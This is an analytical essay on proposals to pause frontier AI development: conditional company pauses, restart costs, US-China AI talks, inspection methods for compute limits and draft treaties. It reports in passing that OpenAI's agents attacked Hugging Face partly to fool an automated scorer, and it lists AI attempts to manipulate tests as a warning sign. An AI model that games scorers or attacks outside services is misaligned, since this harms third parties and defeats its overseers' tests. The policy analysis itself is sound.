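A company that will not stop alone might still promise to stop if its rivals did. Irving disputes that such a promise is always easier to obtain, even though the company would give up nothing until the others moved. The company would later have to decide whether its condition had been met, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about how others would respond, and he observes that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

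In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, which shows how hard it could be to judge whether a rival's pause counts. If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did, its managers could have argued that this pause was too short and too narrow to count. They could also have waited to see how long it would last, and it would have ended before they decided.

Irving's plan also has this difficulty, since the company must judge whether others have followed before it decides to resume. But while staff argue about unclear evidence, a company that has already paused stays paused unless its managers decide to restart, whereas one that has only made a promise keeps training. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts shifts the burden of proof in the same way.

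Amodei's position shows another weakness of conditional promises. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against delays by the United States alone. This condition protects Anthropic and the United States from being exploited. But if every company and government set the same condition, none would stop first, even though all might be willing to stop. Someone would still have to negotiate the freeze or take a first step that others could respond to.

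Anthropic did act alone when it delayed its next model. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Amodei's essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That resembles the staffing part of Irving's plan. But Anthropic tied the delay to its own standards of security and alignment and did not offer to extend it if others joined, so rivals had no particular reason to respond.

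### Whether a lone stop persuades anyone

The argument about persuasion had come up before Alexander's post, in an exchange where David Manheim wrote that a lone halt by one company or country was "not credible without assurances". Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, thought this was too strong. He also thought a voluntary, temporary moratorium was obviously a good idea, although he did not expect it to improve humanity's chances very much by itself.

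Governments have heard AI executives warn of disaster while their companies trained ever larger models, and some officials must have concluded that the executives did not mean it. A company that gave up revenue by pausing would be harder to dismiss. But outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether it had paused for another reason, such as a chip shortage or a model that had turned out badly.

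Events so far give little support to the view that one company can persuade others to pause by going first. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in the summer, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's example led to Anthropic's delay in November. But Irving recommends asking rivals to join in, which neither company did. These cases therefore show that rivals do not automatically copy a pause, but they are much weaker evidence of how rivals would respond to a public invitation with a deadline.

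Lifland would have the United States try something similar. He favours an early pause in AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious before the two negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing. This is much safer for the United States than the demand that Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters, because it does not require the country to stay stopped. A company that pauses alone can also lose customers to its American rivals, a problem that a national pause would avoid by stopping them all.

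A national pause would be more visible than a single company's, but China would still have to believe it was real. American officials would also have to judge whether China was slowing down or only saying so, and they could not do that well without a way to verify it.

### Starting again

A pause that lapses is of little use if the company cannot restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that the AI industry as a whole could not easily restart. In this account, AI progress depends on gradual improvement in computer chips and a rapid increase in investment. The investment continues largely because of momentum, and investors are easily frightened, as they were in November over the troubles of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and research, and leave only the slow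 improvement in chips.

According to wolajacy, never restarting AI development would be a catastrophe, because never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She adds that she may be missing something, since the opposite view seems crazy to her.

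They could both be right about a general pause. A ten-year slump would ruin many investors but still be short compared with the future Grace has in mind. People who want a pause to last for decades might even welcome the difficulty of restarting, as long as it applied to every country.

If one company stopped alone, the rest of the industry would carry on, and money, customers and researchers could move to its rivals. OpenAI's short pause seems to have done it no lasting harm, but no leading company has tried a long one. Irving's plan would limit the damage by keeping the staff together and the products on sale, but researchers who joined to build the most capable models might not stay for a year of other work.

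The example can include this loss. The figures below keep *g* at 5 and assume that the rival would not have stopped otherwise. In every case, the rival has a tenth of the period to respond.

| What the company does | Result if the rival follows | Result if it does not | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and can resume freely | +34.5 | −1.5 | About 4% |
| Pauses, and loses 5 by restarting | +34.5 | −6.5 | About 16% |
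| Pauses, and loses 10 by restarting | +34.5 | −11.5 | 25% |
| Stays stopped for the whole period | +34.5 | −15 | About 30% |

So the right to resume does little to protect a company that would lose 10 by restarting. Before stopping, its managers would want good evidence that others were likely to follow, and they would probably wait for it.

Making it easier to restart also has a drawback. A company that can resume at any time risks little by pausing, but its rivals may doubt that it would stay stopped once they had stopped too. In the basic version of the example, a rival will stop only if it is more than 60% confident that the first company would stay stopped. The company could reassure its rivals by doing something it could not quickly reverse, such as giving up its reserved computing power, but it would then lose far more if they kept going.

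## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

A country that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to continue, so most advocates of a slowdown want an agreement between the United States and China. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow down. Researchers have proposed in some detail what such a promise might contain and how each side could check that the other was keeping it.

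### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced in May 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, during Trump's visit, to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. They went a little further when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results: another exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

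The White House's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), matches this closely but calls AI "Super Intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on this term, but the Chinese government's text used "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty limiting AI would need both governments to use the same words for the same thing.

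Players in RAND's robot insurgency exercises had wanted this kind of private line to China, to use when nobody knew who was behind an attack. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. But no public statement explained who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning would also be an admission of fault, and a government could send one only after the responsible company noticed the problem. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

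Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two countries to use it to gain time for research on controlling AI. Trump did not take up the idea. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

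Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. In the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Xi sounds more willing to cooperate than Trump, but he gives up little by saying so, because shared rules would probably restrain the leading country most, and China is not in the lead. Trump's reluctance is easier to believe, because a president who thinks his country is ahead has an obvious reason to refuse limits. Neither leader has named a limit he would accept for his own country.

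The talks could still be useful. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both would gain from sharing such tests. Carnegie also argues that China has the world's most detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Inspectors could build on that system. Much will depend on who attends. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent mostly technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

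Britain is trying to bring in other countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure a "Manchester Compact". It would ask countries to ensure that people can intervene in AI systems, to report incidents and to allow independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

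None of this would slow AI development directly. Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or weaken it. Even a weak version might help the hotline if it defined what counts as a serious incident.

### How each side could check the other

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a large electricity supply and hundreds of people. If the two countries banned training runs above a certain size, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, what they were being used for, and whether either country had undeclared chips.

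| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Declared chips that have gone missing | Chips that nobody declared | The size of each country's AI industry |
| Inspecting data centres | Extra machines and forbidden connections | Sites the inspectors do not know about | Layout, security and any military work on the same machines |
| Monitoring power use | Large sites, and sites busier than declared | Small sites, or large ones disguised as factories | Which sites would be the best targets |
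| Recording training runs | Runs larger than declared | Work on unrecorded machines | Code, data and training methods |
| Interviewing staff | Projects too small to show up in the hardware | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened | Research plans and the names of key people |
| Gathering intelligence | Secret sites and plans to cheat | Whatever a careful state hides well | The watcher's own sources, if it publishes its evidence |

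A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and compare the totals with what owners declared. They could then try to locate a random sample of the declared chips. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This check would not detect chips smuggled in before the count began.

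Inspectors at the data centres could count machines, install cameras and seal the cables between groups of chips. Chips that pretrain a model together must exchange vast amounts of data, whereas those that run a model for customers can work in small, separate groups. A data centre with only low-bandwidth connections between the groups could therefore keep serving customers but would be of little use for pretraining.

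AI Frontiers expects digital records, site visits and staff interviews together to make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide, and compares hiding one to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for pretraining at a site the inspectors know about, but weaker for reinforcement learning, because much of it looks like serving customers.

Power use helps inspectors find sites that owners leave off their lists. The H100, a common Nvidia chip that serves as a unit for measuring computing power, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, and would show up in grid records and satellite heat images. An owner could hide 1,000 of them inside an ordinary factory. Power meters also show how heavily the chips are being used, but they don't reliably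 reveal the type of computation.

The most direct evidence comes from training records. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so 10,000 of them can do about 10^25 in a month. If a company's records accounted for only 8 × 10^24, inspectors would ask what the remaining capacity was used for. The company could also save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors could repeat the training between a randomly chosen copy and the next to see whether they got the same result.

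This test requires the code, the data and the model, which are the company's most valuable secrets. A sealed computer that both countries had examined could run the test and report only whether the records were accurate. The two governments would first have to agree that neither had tampered with the computer.

Small experiments and new ideas may leave little trace in a data centre, so inspectors would also have to question researchers and protect those who came forward. This would probably work better in the United States, where more than 1,300 AI employees signed a public statement in the summer, than in China, where revealing a state project could lead to prison. But American work is becoming more secret too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to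 use their AI on classified networks.

Intelligence agencies would look for whatever the declarations left out. They already use satellites, intercepted messages and informants, and they need nobody's permission to continue. But they often cannot prove an accusation without revealing how they know.

If each of the six checks independently had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, together they would have an 88% chance. The real figure would be lower because a state that planned to cheat would try to defeat all six at once.

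More intrusive checks would raise it, but they face a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in older treaties, where inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn how to attack. AI makes this worse because the same data centre may serve both shoppers and the armed forces. Rivals could reduce the problem by designing the checks together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that verification methods are relatively suitable for joint research, because the work need not make either side's models more capable.

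### A draft agreement

In November 2025 a group of AI governance researchers published a draft treaty, which Lifland calls Plan S. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence while people kept using today's AI. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10^23. Developers would have to declare any run above 10^22 in advance and let inspectors monitor it.

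These limits are very low. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26. A company could keep its existing frontier models in service but could not train another of the same size.

Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 calculations, so an owner who stayed below the threshold could not do much forbidden training. But they would need only 18 days to reach 10^22, so some work that developers are supposed to declare could still go undetected. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to make sure every new chip entered the register.

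Chip limits would fail if researchers learned to train better models with fewer calculations, so the draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many small, scattered computers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a few people can develop such a method with modest equipment, and inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, informants and national laws.

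A member that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection of an undeclared site. If a country persisted in a dangerous violation, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its AI work or, as a last resort, use military force. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and those countries would face the same measures if they pursued superintelligence. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it could still face these measures afterward.

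Such penalties might work against a small country, but they are much less convincing against the United States and China, which would lead the coalition, for the same reasons that a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe. If the United States caught China cheating, its most realistic response would be to resume its own work. That would deter China only if the United States could restart quickly and had not fallen far behind by the time it discovered the cheating.

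The draft's writers thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, though advances in AI could undermine it. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. A year later, the limits would be harder to introduce because researchers have learned to do more with the same number of calculations.

### Plan A and a pact without trust

Lifland would also accept Plan A, a slowdown deal proposed by his group, the AI Futures Project. (Alexander uses the same name for a worldwide pause.) The group aims to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland thinks this would take many years, so such a deal could not have a fixed end date.

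If the talks failed, the group's Plan B would have the United States resume slowly and look for ways to slow China down. China would know about this fallback during the talks, which might make its leaders more willing to sign but could also lead them to take the offer as an ultimatum.

The AI Futures Project prefers to control the pace by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. It argues against the main alternative, blocking models that are too capable for existing safety measures. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes something closer to that alternative in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She doubts that the two countries can negotiate a permanent speed limit or agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. She proposes that they agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which early warning signs would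 require both to slow or pause specified work.

The signs might include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, a sharp improvement in dangerous biological or hacking abilities, or an unusual increase in computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The chance of getting caught and the penalties would only need to be high enough that cheating is not worth the risk for either side.

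This would be easier to sign than Plan S, because neither government would have to stop anything on the first day, but it would be harder to apply. Depending on where negotiators set the thresholds, at least two of Wagman's signs might already have appeared. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code that Anthropic accepted, according to Anthropic figures in the Fudan University analysis, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to fool an automated scorer.

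A government would also have to report that its own leading company had crossed a capability threshold, just when that company was pulling ahead. Unlike counting chips, measuring an unreleased model's hacking ability is nearly impossible for outsiders without the company's cooperation.

Wagman draws on years of work against money laundering, including a senior role at the Financial Action Task Force. Governments set up the task force to judge each other's controls, and it publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. The system requires very little trust, but it works mainly because most countries badly need access to foreign banks. Neither the United States nor China depends on the rest of the world in that way for AI.

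### Who should take the first step

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first, but Amodei would accept only a joint, verified pause. Lifland quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland thinks Amodei is too confident that the United States could make the risk very small mainly by slowing down at home.

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long the United States could pause alone. If the lead is nine months and the United States stops completely while China continues at its present speed, China catches up in nine months, or in 18 if the United States only halves its speed.

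These figures assume that China's progress does not depend on America's. China might slow down if it had no new American models to learn from, and *America First* maintains that only the United States can produce a frontier model. China might also speed up if it saw a chance to overtake. In either case, a pause by the United States alone would probably be too short to negotiate a full treaty. The second round of the INF talks, which dealt with a much better understood technology, took nearly three years.

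China also seems unlikely to take an American pause as a sign of good faith. The Fudan University analysis treats Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause with suspicion, noting that the company had filed for its stock market listing three days before the call and released new models five days after it. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Anyone who believes this could easily see an American pause as weakness. A pause that Chinese inspectors could confirm would be harder to dismiss.

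The two countries could therefore test the inspections before either paused. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on how to check compliance. For AI, engineers from both countries could take turns trying to hide a training run in a data centre that neither considered sensitive. They would learn which checks worked without weakening either country's position.

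Making the cuts in small matching steps would limit how far either side could fall behind if the other cheated, but equal steps become more dangerous as the agreement proceeds. Suppose both countries start with ten units of computing power for AI research, and each gives up one unit per step. If one side cheated at the first step, the honest side would have nine units against ten, or 90% of its rival's computing power. At the fifth step it would have five against six, or 83%. At the ninth it would have one against two, or 50%, and at the tenth it would have none against one.

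The countries could avoid this by giving up a fixed share of their remaining computing power at each step. If each step removed a fifth, an honest side that noticed cheating before the next step would always have at least 80% of its rival's computing power. If both sides complied, ten steps would leave each with about 11% of what it started with. If cheating went unnoticed for three steps, the honest side would be down to about 51% of its rival's computing power. With steps of a tenth it would still have 73%, but the countries would need about 22 steps to make the same overall cut. The safe size of a step depends on how quickly inspectors can detect cheating.

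The two countries do not start out equal, though. If the United States had 40 units and China had ten, cutting both by a fifth would keep the ratio at four to one for as long as the agreement lasted. China might reject permanent inferiority, and the United States might refuse any schedule that ended in equality. A 1922 naval treaty set the ratio of British, American and Japanese battleships at 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

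### Hidden sites and better methods

The Fudan University analysis gives three reasons to doubt that any pause could cover every developer. Developers can train models secretly in private data centres, thousands of start-ups and laboratories work on AI, and new models appear every few weeks or months, much faster than governments negotiate. The number of developers matters less than it seems, because very few have enough chips to train a frontier model. Secret sites are a more serious problem, and how serious depends on the limit the pause sets.

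A strict limit on computation is much harder to police than a loose one because a cheat needs fewer chips to exceed it. Performing 10^26 calculations in a month would take about 100,000 H100s and the electricity of a small city. Performing 10^24, the limit in Plan S, would take 1,000 H100s, which would fit in one ordinary building.

A loose limit goes out of date sooner than a strict one. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today will need only 10^24 in a little over four years. If they cut them to a tenth every year, the same drop will take two years. Negotiators could start with a loose limit that they can verify now and lower it regularly, but each reduction would make violations easier to hide. Plan S tries to avoid this problem by banning the research behind the better methods, so it depends on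 the part of the agreement that inspectors are least able to check.

### Export controls and a permanent authority

The United States has used export controls to deny China the best chips, and it would now be asking China to report every chip it has. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the strains on the relationship. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington would use a register of their chips to choose its next restrictions.

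Export controls also make chips harder to count. Chips smuggled into China don't appear in legitimate records, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. The more chips China makes itself, the less inspectors can learn from factories elsewhere. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, there would be some time for a bargain in which the United States sold China better chips that came with monitoring. If the agreement then collapsed, China would keep the chips and the United States would have lost part of its lead.

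Other opponents fear that an agreement would give too much power to the body enforcing it. That body could see inside every large data centre, decide which research was too dangerous, and call for sanctions or force against those who disobeyed. It might use this power to protect the companies and countries already in front. Trump's opposition to global regulation partly reflects this worry. Countries other than the United States and China have more reason to worry, because Plan S would bind them to limits that those two had largely designed. China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times, and those countries might ask why the limits should apply to them before they have gained much from AI.

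Governments could have the agreement expire every few years unless both sides renew it. That would reassure people who fear a permanent authority, but it would bring back the commitment problem. As the end date approached, each side would expect the other to be preparing to race, and would have good reason to start preparing first.
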